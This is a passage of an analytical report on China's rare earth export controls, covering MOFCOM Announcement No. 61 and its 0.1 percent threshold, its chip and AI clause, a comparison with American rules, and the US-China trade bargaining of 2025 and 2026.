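The system formally covers companies that mine, separate, smelt, process, recycle or trade rare earths, and products from ore to finished magnets. Jackson and Jin's sources said the system was starting with magnet producers, with the whole production chain as a long-term goal. They also said Beijing wanted to stop smuggling, illegal mining and tax evasion. The database is therefore partly a tool for regulating a domestic industry that has long had an illegal side, and China might have built it even without a trade war.

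In August 2025, the industry ministry and two other government bodies issued stricter rules for companies that mine, smelt and separate rare earths. Only approved companies may do this work. They must record where their products go and for what purpose, and file the data by the 10th of each month (Xu 2025, *China Issues New Rules to Tighten Rare Earth Management*). Companies that break the rules may face limits on future production. The rules also extend China's production quotas to imported raw materials processed in the country.

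Together with the licences, these records could make diversion much easier to detect. If a refiner reports selling ten tonnes of dysprosium oxide to a magnet maker whose recorded sales account for only six tonnes, officials can ask what happened to the other four. Before, they would have had to find the discrepancy in the companies' own books.

### What officials can and cannot see

The Chinese state now receives information about a controlled magnet at several stages.

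| Stage | Who reports | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sale | Producers and traders | Volumes and customers' names |
| Licence application | Exporter, with the buyer's documents | End user, end use and technical details; sometimes production data |
| Customs | Exporter | Shipment and its control code |
| After delivery | Exporter | Arrival, installation and use |

Suppose a factory in Ningbo sells five tonnes of dysprosium magnets to a motor maker in Stuttgart. Chinese officials can see the producer, the buyer, the quantity and the stated purpose, and probably the carmaker that will receive the motors. The exporter must later confirm that the magnets arrived and report what the motor maker did with them.

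That last report depends on what the buyer tells the exporter. If the motor maker sells some of the motors to a drone manufacturer instead, China cannot detect this from the magnets. A magnet has no electronics, so it cannot transmit its location or be disabled remotely, as a chip could with some proposed functions. The published descriptions of the database mention volumes, customers and purposes, but not a serial number for each magnet. China can ask to inspect the German factory, though it would probably need Germany's agreement. Otherwise, its main sanction is to refuse the next licence.

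The system therefore tracks transactions and declared uses rather than how products operate after delivery. It gives officials detailed knowledge of the supply chain, but a determined buyer can mislead them about where a magnet ends up.

### Rewards for reporting violations

People in the trade may know what is missing from the records, and in 2026 MOFCOM made it easier for them to report it. Its Announcement No. 26, published on June 24 and in force since July 1, created an online platform and a telephone line for reporting export control violations involving strategic minerals, including rare earths. Named informants may receive a reward if the ministry confirms the violation, and companies that report themselves can expect lighter penalties. According to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026), the ministry also accepts anonymous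 reports.

The text from China's Ministry of Commerce lists 13 kinds of reportable conduct. They include exporting without a licence, shipping through a third country to avoid the controls, and taking a product apart so that the controls don't cover its parts. Informants can also report banks, shippers and customs agents that knowingly help, and people who pass on controlled technology through consulting, joint research or a new job. The rule on technology matters because foreign companies trying to build their own refineries need experienced Chinese engineers. The list also covers anyone who accepts a foreign government's export control inspection without permission, which the dual-use regulations already forbade.

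A ministry spokesperson called such reporting a common international practice, according to Xinhua's *China improves handling of reports on violations concerning export control* (2026). This is fair, since the United States also pays some informants who report export control violations. Chinese law had given everyone the right to report violations since 2020, so the main additions are the dedicated channel and the detailed list.

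*China's new front in rare earth export violations* (Xu, 2026) reports that, on the day of the announcement, Japan confirmed that Chinese authorities had detained two of its citizens over alleged smuggling of rare earth-related goods. Both worked for a major Japanese company, and the authorities had held them in Dalian since May, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026). Employees of foreign companies in China therefore risk detention if they mishandle controlled minerals.

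## The October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods and advanced chips

The April 2025 licences covered rare earths and magnets leaving China, but not the products that foreign factories made with them. On October 9, 2025, MOFCOM set out to control some of those products too. Its Announcement No. 61 required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for certain sales to one another, and set up a separate review for uses in advanced chips and AI. MOFCOM issued five related announcements the same day, and all six are suspended until January 10, 2027.

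Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes No. 61 as China's first use of its own de minimis and foreign direct product rules. Geopolitechs disagrees, citing reported warnings to South Korean manufacturers in April 2025. Those warnings went to particular companies, whereas No. 61 was a published rule that applied to everyone.

An American rule probably triggered the new controls. On September 29, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, which affected thousands of Chinese firms. A MOFCOM spokesperson presented the controls as a response both to this "Affiliates Rule" and to the diversion of Chinese rare earths, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). As with the gallium controls in 2023, the American measure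 probably came too late to explain more than the timing of China's response.

### Which goods need a licence

CSET's translation of the rule, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), has eight clauses. Clause 1 requires people and organizations outside mainland China to get a MOFCOM licence before they export three kinds of goods to any country other than China:

- listed products made abroad, if listed Chinese raw materials account for at least 0.1 percent of their value
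- listed materials and products made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology
- listed materials and products that come from China.

An appendix lists the goods in two parts. Part 1 has 13 raw materials: the seven metals that China had controlled since April, four alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. Part 2 has samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium, "parts, components and assemblies" containing any of these magnets, and thin-film targets.

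Yttrium oxide, which protects chipmaking tools from plasma, is listed in neither part. Exporting it from China requires a licence, but a foreign toolmaker could coat a component with it and export the component without falling under No. 61.

**The value threshold.** The calculation for the first kind of goods is:

Chinese share = value of the Chinese Part 1 materials ÷ value of the foreign-made Part 2 product

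A licence is required if the controlled rare earths make up 0.1 percent or more of the product's value. The usual American threshold of 25 percent would be almost useless to China because rare earths make up so little of a product's cost. A motor containing $4 of dysprosium would reach 25 percent only if the whole motor cost $16 or less, but it reaches 0.1 percent at any price up to $4,000. The announcement does not specify how to value the dysprosium once it is inside a magnet, or whether to use the Chinese price or the price abroad.

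**Chinese technology.** The second kind of goods need not contain any Chinese material. CSET's translation suggests they must, but the Chinese text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号 公布对境外相关稀土物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025), requires only that the technology come from China. The rule covers technologies for mining, separation, metal smelting, magnet making and recycling. If a Malaysian refinery used a Chinese process to separate Australian ore, it would need a MOFCOM licence to export the dysprosium oxide to Japan.

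The announcement sets no minimum for how much Chinese technology a plant must use, and no cut-off date for when the plant acquired it. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, reads the clause as covering all Chinese technology in these fields, whether or not China lists it separately. The clause would therefore give MOFCOM some control over exports from any foreign refinery or magnet factory that had acquired technology from Chinese firms.

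The third kind, **re-exported Chinese goods**, has no value threshold. A dealer in Rotterdam who bought dysprosium metal from China would need a licence to sell it to a laboratory in Sweden. MOFCOM's gallium notice of December 2024 also applied to Chinese goods already abroad, but only to stop them from reaching the United States, while No. 61 covers every destination except China.

This breadth is unusual even under China's own rules. MOFCOM based No. 61 on Article 49 of the dual-use regulations and applied that article worldwide. CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026), written by a Chinese trade lawyer, interprets Article 49 as a limited power, typically for high-risk cases such as military buyers.

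### Buyers and uses that MOFCOM would refuse

Clauses 2 and 3 say that officials will "in principle" refuse licences for sales to foreign military users, and for sales of goods that could possibly be used for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military purposes or improving "military potential". CTILS notes that MOFCOM has not defined a foreign military user, which makes it hard for companies to check their customers. For example, it is unclear whether a shipyard that builds both ferries and frigates would count.

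Officials will also refuse sales to companies on the control list or the watch list. This was a change for the watch list, because listing had previously meant only extra checks. If No. 61 comes back into force unchanged, a German factory could expect to be refused permission to sell motors containing Chinese dysprosium to the Japanese companies that MOFCOM put on the watch list in February 2026.

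The same refusal extends to subsidiaries and branches in which a listed company holds 50 percent or more. If a listed American arms maker owned 60 percent of a medical scanner firm, MOFCOM would in principle refuse a licence to supply that firm with controlled magnets, even if the firm itself was not on any list. The American Affiliates Rule works similarly but also adds together the stakes of several listed owners. The Chinese text contains no explicit provision for adding stakes, so it would seem not to cover a firm in which two listed companies each held 30 percent.

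Clause 5 exempts humanitarian uses such as emergency medicine and disaster relief. The exporter must email MOFCOM within ten working days of the shipment and promise that the goods will not harm China's security or interests.

### The chip and AI clause

Clause 4 covers applications in which the final use of the goods is one of the following:

- developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below
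- developing or producing memory chips with 256 layers or more
- making the production equipment, test equipment or materials for chips at those levels
- research and development of AI with potential military uses.

MOFCOM decides these applications case by case under clause 4, whereas clauses 2 and 3 call for refusal in principle. Clause 4 is therefore neither a ban nor a guarantee of approval. CTILS's guide places the chip and AI uses under the heading "generally not approved", but nothing in clause 4 supports that.

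The 14-nanometre generation of chip manufacturing is more than a decade old, so the limit covers every leading AI processor. The memory limit is set at a layer count in the hundreds, which is found in flash memory, the type used to store data. It does not appear to cover the high-bandwidth memory beside an AI processor, which is a different type with far fewer layers.

The clause affects chipmakers through what they buy. A chip factory needs sputtering targets to deposit thin films, and its lithography and etching machines need motors with heat-resistant magnets. If a supplier outside China makes the targets or magnets with Chinese rare earths, MOFCOM could slow or stop the shipment. Finished chips are not on the list of controlled goods, so a Korean chipmaker would not need a Chinese licence to sell them.

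Law firms disagree about which goods the clause covers. It seems more likely to cover only goods that need a licence under clause 1, because it appears in an announcement about rare earths, between provisions that deal with those licences. Squire Patton Boggs interprets it as applying to every item under Chinese export control, which would include gallium and germanium. The wording leaves room for this interpretation because it refers to "export applications" without specifying which ones.

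The wording on AI is the vaguest part. MOFCOM has not explained what "potential military uses" means, and a general-purpose AI model that can write software or analyse images arguably has some. Rare earths are used in AI research only indirectly, for example in the fan motors and disk drives of a data centre, so it is unclear whether the supplier of a cooling fan would have to find out what its customer's models can do. The boundary between clauses 3 and 4 is also unclear, since AI that improves "military potential" should lead to refusal under clause 3 rather than case-by-case review under clause 4.

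Foreign applicants must submit the same kinds of documents as Chinese exporters, in Chinese. MOFCOM would therefore learn who supplies the advanced chip factories even if it approved every application.

### The declaration passed down the supply chain

A motor maker in Japan may not know where the dysprosium in its magnets came from. Clause 7 addresses this with a "Declaration of Compliance", which starts in China and travels with the goods.

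A Chinese exporter of Part 1 materials must give the foreign buyer a declaration listing the Chinese rare earth share as 100 percent. Each later seller of goods under No. 61 must calculate a new share and give the next recipient a new declaration. The standard form includes a warning that the recipient will need a MOFCOM licence to export the goods, or to export a new product in which the share exceeds 0.1 percent. Buyers may demand a declaration from their suppliers, but they must still make their own checks.

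The Chinese text of clause 7 of the announcement requires Chinese exporters to issue declarations for Part 1 materials, although CSET's English translation refers to Part 2 products. Under the Chinese text, a Chinese company that exports finished magnets therefore seems to have no duty to declare the dysprosium in them, even though a foreign buyer that builds the magnets into a motor would have to count that dysprosium.

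CISTEC expects the declarations to be a considerable burden because they apply to assemblies several steps removed from the raw material and to sales within a single country. The declarations also reveal some cost information, because a customer that knows a magnet's price and rare earth percentage can estimate what the materials are worth.

No. 61 sets no penalties of its own. CTILS points to the dual-use regulations, which impose fines of five to ten times the value of the illegal sales.

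### A worked example

Suppose a Japanese company buys 8 grams of Chinese dysprosium metal for $4 and uses it in a magnet that sells for $40. A second Japanese company builds the magnet into a motor, which it sells for $400 to a Dutch toolmaker. The toolmaker puts ten of these motors into a $5 million machine for making advanced chips. The figures are invented, and the table assumes that every part of No. 61 is in force.

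| Sale | Chinese share of value | MOFCOM licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium metal, China to Japan | 100% | Yes, under the April 2025 rules |
| Magnet, within Japan | $4 ÷ $40 = 10% | Probably not, but the seller must issue a declaration |
| Motor, Japan to the Netherlands | $4 ÷ $400 = 1% | Yes, if No. 61 covers motors |
| Machine, Netherlands to South Korea | $40 ÷ $5 million = 0.0008% | Unclear |
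| Machine, Netherlands to China | $40 ÷ $5 million = 0.0008% | No, because clause 1 covers only exports to other countries |

The motor's share is ten times the threshold, so the Japanese company would need Beijing's permission to sell a Japanese product to a Dutch customer. Because the motor will go into a machine for making advanced chips, MOFCOM would review the application case by case. The motor would need no licence if the dysprosium had been mined and refined outside China and no one had used Chinese technology to mine it, refine it or make the magnet.

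It is less certain whether the rules cover the sale of the magnet inside Japan. Clause 1 refers to exports to "countries or regions outside of China", which seems to exclude a sale between two Japanese companies, but Squire Patton Boggs considers it unclear whether "export" includes a transfer within one country. American rules, by contrast, explicitly control such transfers.

### When the motor is inside a machine

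It is not certain that No. 61 covers the motor itself. SMM's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025) says that MOFCOM exempted motors from the April 2025 licences because they had gone through further "deep processing". CISTEC thinks it unclear whether this exemption carries over. The wording of the new list suggests that it does not. Part 2 expressly includes parts, components and assemblies containing magnets, and that entry would cover little if MOFCOM exempted everything that had been processed further.

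The Dutch machine is harder to classify because the list mentions assemblies but not complete machines. The machine may therefore not be a Part 2 product. If it counts as an assembly, its Chinese share is far below 0.1 percent. Either way, the toolmaker would not need a licence to ship it to South Korea.

The standard declaration form, however, applies the threshold to "each independently usable item". If the item is the whole machine, the share remains 0.0008 percent, but if it is each motor inside, the share is 1 percent and the machine would need a licence. The whole machine is the more natural reading because, although a motor can run on its own, nobody buys a chipmaking machine to use its motors separately. Mayer Brown repeats the phrase in its advice to manufacturers without settling what it means.

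For a company like ASML, a $5 million machine would need to contain $5,000 worth of listed Chinese materials before the rule applied under the first interpretation, while one cheap motor would be enough under the second. Geopolitechs cited a source familiar with ASML who said the company was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

Spare parts would be a problem under either interpretation. If a motor failed at the Korean factory and the Dutch toolmaker sent a replacement, the motor would cross the border by itself, with a Chinese share of 1 percent. A chip factory could therefore receive its machines without Chinese approval but need approval for the parts to keep them running. Clause 6 gives an email address where companies can ask whether their goods need a licence.

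### The other five announcements

Announcement No. 62, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 62 号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), requires a licence to export technology for any stage of the rare earth supply chain, from mining to recycling, or for assembling, repairing and upgrading the production lines. "Export" includes sharing technology through teaching, consulting, joint research or employment, even inside China if the recipient is foreign. Exporters also need a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods and services if they know that these will substantially help a foreign rare earth project. Chinese citizens may not give such projects substantial help without permission, a restriction that Geopolitechs compares to the American ban on "US persons" supporting advanced chipmaking in China. The rule exempts basic research, technology that is already public and what an ordinary patent application requires.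 JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, warns that a Chinese employee of a Japanese subsidiary would probably need a licence to send controlled documents to headquarters in Japan.

Nos. 55 to 58 are ordinary controls on goods and technology leaving China. No. 55 covers superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond powder, and the equipment for making them. No. 56 covers 26 kinds of rare earth processing equipment and three groups of auxiliary materials. No. 57 adds holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the seven rare earths already controlled. No. 58 covers high-performance lithium batteries, cathode materials and graphite anode materials, and the equipment and technology to make them. JETRO expects Nos. 56 and 62 together to make it harder to build a rare earth supply chain outside China, because new plants would lose access to both the latest Chinese machines and Chinese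 expertise.

### What took effect before the suspension

Announcement No. 62 and the part of No. 61 on re-exported Chinese goods took effect on October 9. The 0.1 percent rule and the rule on Chinese technology were due to follow on December 1. Nos. 55 to 58 were due to start on November 8, according to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. MOFCOM suspended all six announcements on November 7.

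The re-export and technology controls were in force for about four weeks. During that time, the dealer in Rotterdam needed a licence to sell Chinese dysprosium metal to Sweden, and a Chinese engineer needed one to advise a foreign refinery. The rules on foreign-made products had not taken effect, so the chip clause could have applied only to re-exported Chinese goods, and the Japanese motor in the example has never needed a Chinese licence.

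There is therefore no real evidence of how MOFCOM would use the chip clause or calculate the 0.1 percent share. CTILS still advises companies to prepare, since MOFCOM has suspended the announcements without withdrawing them.

### Comparison with the American rules

Geopolitechs matches each part of clause 1 to a section of the American export regulations. Most of the remaining clauses have American counterparts too.

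| Announcement No. 61 | American counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products with at least 0.1% Chinese rare earth content | De minimis rule, usually 25% | China's threshold is much lower but applies only to listed products |
| Foreign goods made with Chinese rare earth technology | Foreign direct product rule | The American rule also covers goods made with American equipment, but mostly for certain countries or buyers |
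| Chinese goods re-exported from another country | Re-export controls on American goods | The American rules cover far more goods, but the need for a licence depends on the destination |
| Refusal for listed companies and subsidiaries they own by 50% or more | Entity List and Affiliates Rule | The American rule adds together the stakes of several listed owners |
| Refusal for military users and uses | Military end-use rules | The American rules name a few countries, while China's cover every foreign military |
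| Case-by-case review for advanced chips and AI | Chip controls of October 2022 | The American controls target China and normally lead to refusal |
| Exemption for humanitarian uses | Licence exceptions for some donations | China requires a report after each shipment |
| Declaration to the next recipient | Notice on export invoices | The American notice gives no percentage |

Geopolitechs calls the technical limits in the chip clause almost identical to the American ones. Both countries set the limit for logic chips at about 14 nanometres, but the American limit for flash memory is 128 layers, half the Chinese figure.

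China's version could require a licence for a motor sold between two close American allies for entirely civilian use, which American rules would seldom do. But it is milder on advanced chips, for which it sets up a review, whereas the United States began in 2022 with a near-ban on the most important items. China's list of goods is also much shorter. Comparing only the thresholds, 0.1 percent against 25 percent, makes No. 61 look more extreme than it is.

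### MOFCOM's defence

On the day of the announcements, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said No. 61 was needed because foreign organizations and individuals had been passing on Chinese rare earths, either directly or after processing, for military and other sensitive uses. This is a plausible reason for controlling foreign-made products, because a licence at the Chinese border can't stop a foreign factory from turning civilian magnets into missile parts. It does not explain why the rule covers civilian products everywhere, since the ministry could have used Article 49 to control only sales to military buyers.

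The security argument is even weaker for the controls on technology. In an interview summarized by Geopolitechs, Cheng Hui, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, defended these controls and described China's rare earth expertise as key to keeping it at the top of the global value chain. Protecting an industry's lead is an economic aim, like those that made China's old export quotas so hard to defend at the WTO.

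MOFCOM gave a fuller defence on October 12, after President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and controls on critical software. A spokesperson called the measures "normal actions" to improve the export control system and made several claims that can be checked.

The best-known claim is that "China's export controls are not export bans". This is broadly accurate for the October rules, which require licences and make refusal mandatory only for certain buyers and uses. It was wrong about Chinese controls in general, because the December 2024 bans on mineral sales to the United States and on dual-use sales to the American military were still in force when the claim was made. US officials could also say that most of their own controls are licence requirements, so the distinction does little to separate the two systems.

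The spokesperson added that all compliant applications for civilian use "can get approval". The European Chamber's survey a month earlier had found a low approval rate, so foreign companies had reason to doubt this. The ministry also expected the effect on supply chains to be "very limited". Most of the rules never took effect, so that prediction cannot be tested.

MOFCOM then compared the two countries' control lists, citing about 900 items on China's dual-use list and more than 3,000 on the American one. These figures support the claim that the American system is larger, but they are a poor measure of how much trade each system affects. A single Chinese entry, for parts and assemblies containing certain magnets, could cover thousands of products. China's total also leaves out its separate catalogue of restricted technologies. Many American entries come from lists that the United States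 has agreed with dozens of other governments, whereas China introduced its rare earth controls on its own.

The ministry was right that the American de minimis threshold can be as low as zero, which is stricter than the 0.1 percent China applies as standard to everything in Part 2. But the United States applies the zero threshold only to some items, including certain chipmaking machines, and its general threshold is 25 percent.

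MOFCOM's broadest charge was that American criticism showed a "double standard". This is largely fair, since the United States had used nearly every legal mechanism in No. 61 before China did. The United States requires a Dutch company to get an American licence for a machine made in the Netherlands, so it can't easily object in principle when China requires a Chinese licence for a motor made in Japan. But the charge also applies to MOFCOM. In the same remarks, it condemned the United States for "long-arm jurisdiction" over chips and chipmaking equipment. It had also called the American Affiliates Rule "extremely egregious" ten days before it published its own 50 percent rule.

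## Mineral controls as bargaining tools, 2025 to 2026

China suspended the October 2025 rules within a month of announcing them, under a trade deal with the United States. The two governments had already bargained over rare earths in Geneva in May and in London in June. The concessions are mostly on record, but it is often unclear which was given in return for which, because official statements tend to list them without linking them.

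| Round | What China did | What the United States did | Who linked the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Promised to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures | Cut tariffs | Both, without naming rare earths |
| London, June 2025 | Promised to approve eligible exports of controlled items | Withdrew new restrictions, including one on chip design software | Both |
| H20 decision, July 2025 | Announced nothing new | Agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip | American officials only |
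| Busan, October 2025 | Suspended the October rules | Suspended the Affiliates Rule | MOFCOM, by pairing them |
| Washington, September 2026 | Agreed to two more months | Agreed to two more months | Both |

### Geneva and London

By early May 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. In Geneva the two governments agreed to cut both by 115 percentage points. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since April 2.

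American officials thought this promise covered the rare earth licensing requirements that China had imposed on April 4. But the requirements applied to exports to every country, and MOFCOM had justified them on national security grounds, so Beijing could argue that they were not countermeasures against the United States. China suspended its listings of some American companies but kept the licensing requirements. Magnet exports stayed low, and on May 30 President Trump accused China of violating the agreement.

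In late May the US Commerce Department had told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip design software, that they needed licences to sell it to China. Engineers use this software to lay out and test a circuit before a factory makes it, and Chinese alternatives were much weaker for advanced chips. The department also held up exports of jet engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics.

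The London talks on June 9 and 10 led to an exchange of concessions. MOFCOM announced on June 27 that China would approve eligible applications to export controlled items and the United States would "correspondingly" cancel a series of restrictions. The statement did not mention rare earths or software, but within a week the software companies said the United States had lifted the licence requirement.

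The United States dropped the software restriction after about six weeks to secure a supply of magnets, which suggests that the restriction was not protecting the country from a military threat. China gave up less in legal terms, because it promised only to approve applications that met its existing rules. It kept the licensing system and could slow approvals again.

### Was the H20 part of the price?

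The evidence for a link between rare earths and Nvidia's H20 comes only from American officials. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths. After Nvidia announced in July that it expected licences for the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the licensing decision to the magnet agreement, and Bessent said American negotiators had used the chip in the Geneva and London talks. MOFCOM said the Americans had acted on their own initiative.

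Washington had other reasons to allow the H20 sales. Nvidia had lobbied for them, and Lutnick argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. American officials also had an interest in presenting the decision as part of a bargain, because critics in Congress thought it gave away too much. China's restrictions on magnets probably helped secure the sales, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the design software. Chinese regulators soon cited security concerns to discourage companies from buying the H20, so Beijing may not have valued the concession highly.

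### The Busan deal

Trump responded to the October rules by threatening a 100 percent tariff. Negotiators then met in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi settled the deal in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025.

In a single paragraph of its account, MOFCOM said that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and that China would suspend its October 9 measures for a year. This is the clearest official pairing of an American and a Chinese export control. In the next paragraph, on shipping, MOFCOM went further and said China's suspension would begin "once the U.S. suspension takes effect". The ministry may have avoided such conditional wording for the October rules because it had called them normal regulation, and a rule needed for national security should not depend on whether another government suspends one of its own.

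The American version, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), lists each side's actions separately, without pairing them. It also includes a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed mineral controls, whereas MOFCOM mentioned only the October measures and did not refer to the general licences that Washington said it had won. American magnet buyers had reason to plan their purchases around MOFCOM's version, since the ministry issues the licences.

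Suspending the Affiliates Rule was a substantial American concession. The rule had extended Entity List restrictions to about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin (2025), a Chinese business news outlet. China also got a cut in American tariffs. In return, the White House expected it to buy soybeans, act against fentanyl ingredients and end its investigations of American chip companies, so it is impossible to tell how much China gained from the October rules alone.

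MOFCOM carried out its side through two notices. Announcement No. 70 suspended all six October measures from November 7, 2025 to November 10, 2026, according to GvW (2025), a German law firm. Announcement No. 72 suspended the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The main American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in force, as did China's April 2025 licensing requirements for rare earths. The White House list of minerals due for general licences omits tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum, which MOFCOM had restricted in February 2025. *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes the February restrictions as a response to tariffs.

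Each government had therefore traded away its newest controls and kept most of the older ones. That creates a bad incentive, because a government that expects to negotiate can gain by introducing a control it is willing to give up.

### The truce in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. The meetings before Shenzhen set up trade and investment bodies and extended the truce to January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13.

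Bessent announced the trade truce extension on September 23, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. On November 9, the day before Announcement No. 70 was due to expire, MOFCOM extended it by two months.

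The United States had also set an end date for its side of the exchange, suspending the Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026, "absent a future extension" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Bessent's announcement covered the whole Busan arrangement, which should include this suspension. China extended its own suspension the same day, which also suggests that it expected Washington to do likewise.

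The Shenzhen meeting brought no visible progress on minerals. The United States wanted China to ease its rare earth restrictions, but Beijing's account of the meeting mentioned neither rare earths nor chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Rare earth shipments remained far below their level before the 2025 trade war. China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised, but had bought only a fraction of the other promised farm goods. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may extend the truce.

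Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records one remark on AI. Xi proposed closer communication on AI's security risks and said it must always remain under human control. The report does not connect this remark to limits on chips or minerals.

### Is China keeping the controls ready?

The length of the extensions is weak evidence of Chinese intentions because both governments agreed to the January deadline. Bessent said they were exploring a "bigger deal" to replace a series of small ones, and a short extension keeps pressure on both sides to finish such talks. Alternatively, neither side may have wanted to commit before the meetings in Shenzhen and Miami.

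China suspended the October controls, although MOFCOM could have withdrawn them and published new ones if it ever needed them. The suspended rules are already written and return automatically when the suspension ends, so foreign companies must stay prepared to comply. In its Busan statement, the ministry also promised to "study and refine specific plans". This may refer to revising the rules, but it could equally mean working out the details of the suspension.

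Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official quoted by AsiaOne, said China had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once and would do it "step by step". That fits the slow recovery in rare earth shipments. However, Shen no longer speaks for the government, and the United States has acted similarly by suspending the Affiliates Rule without repealing it.

If the talks fail, the October rules return after January 10, but the gallium ban stays suspended until January 27. China could use those 17 days to see how Washington responds before deciding whether to restore the ban.

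China also showed restraint in November 2026. The day after Washington issued its rule on remote access to AI chips, the foreign ministry vowed to take "necessary measures", according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). But a week later MOFCOM extended the suspension of the gallium ban. In 2023 and 2024, China had followed three foreign chip measures with mineral restrictions within days. It is keeping the controls ready but no longer answers every new chip rule with them. The truce may have discouraged retaliation, since restoring the ban would put the American concessions at risk.

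The truce did not stop smaller restrictions. In June 2026, for example, China added MP Materials and USA Rare Earth to its control list. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the move largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports, but expects it to raise costs and cause delays for American rare earth projects.

### Nexperia's chips

The October 2025 dispute over Nexperia involved finished chips, not minerals. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and appliances. It makes many of them in Europe, then sends them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for testing and packaging. Carmakers buy the chips in huge quantities, and a missing part that costs a few cents can stop an assembly line.

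The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On September 29, 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to companies Wingtech owned, including Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to gain the power to block major decisions at Nexperia. It said it feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator's control.

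On October 4 MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain parts. Honda cut production in North America later that month because it could not get enough chips.

The immediate trigger was the Dutch takeover of control at Nexperia. The takeover was not itself an export control, but an American one, the coming ownership rule, lay behind it. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption from the rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. Beijing could reasonably see the two measures as connected, although its export halt mainly hurt carmakers that had no part in either.

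The ownership dispute outlasted the export halt. The White House listed the resumption of Nexperia's shipments among China's commitments at Busan, while MOFCOM referred only to "individual cases involving relevant enterprises". MOFCOM then exempted chips for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. But Nexperia's European managers had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Dongguan plant, so it lacked material even after exports became legal again. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company's management and kept Zhang suspended.

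### The restrictions on Japan

In November 2025 Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to use force alongside an ally. China demanded a retraction, and Takaichi refused.

On January 6, 2026, MOFCOM banned all exports of dual-use items to Japan's military, for military purposes, or for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military. The ban also covers people in third countries who pass on these goods from China. A ministry spokesperson cited Japanese remarks about Taiwan as the reason. In February, MOFCOM put a group of Japanese companies on its control list and 20 more, including the carmaker Subaru, on its watch list. According to Global Times, the ministry said the listings were meant to curb Japan's "remilitarization".

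China imposed these measures in response to a political and military dispute. Japan restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but it had done so since 2023, and MOFCOM did not give that as the reason. The case therefore resembles the rare earth stoppage of 2010 more than the gallium controls of 2023. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that China cuts off supplies only to deter other governments from doing the same to China.

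China can more easily defend the part of the ban that covers Japan's military. Many governments refuse to supply the armed forces of a country they might have to fight, and American rules bar many exports to China's military. The last category of buyer is harder to defend. Almost any large Japanese manufacturer could contribute something to military strength, so officials can use the wording to refuse civilian companies too. Chinese gallium exports to Japan stopped for four months before resuming, which suggests that the ban also affected companies that don't make weapons.

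China extended two suspensions in November 2026, one covering sales to the United States and the other covering the October 2025 rules. Neither lifts the restrictions on Japan. Japan also has less to offer in a bargain, because Beijing wants it to change its position on Taiwan and has not asked it to remove a particular export control.

### How long the leverage can last

*Rocks vs. Chips* places China's strength upstream in the supply chain, in raw and refined materials, and America's downstream, in the designs, machines and software that turn materials into advanced products. The paper argues that China's position is powerful but "potentially eroding", because after each restriction other countries become more willing to pay extra for safer supplies. China must therefore choose materials that buyers need and cannot quickly work together to replace, and that it can restrict without badly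 hurting its own producers.

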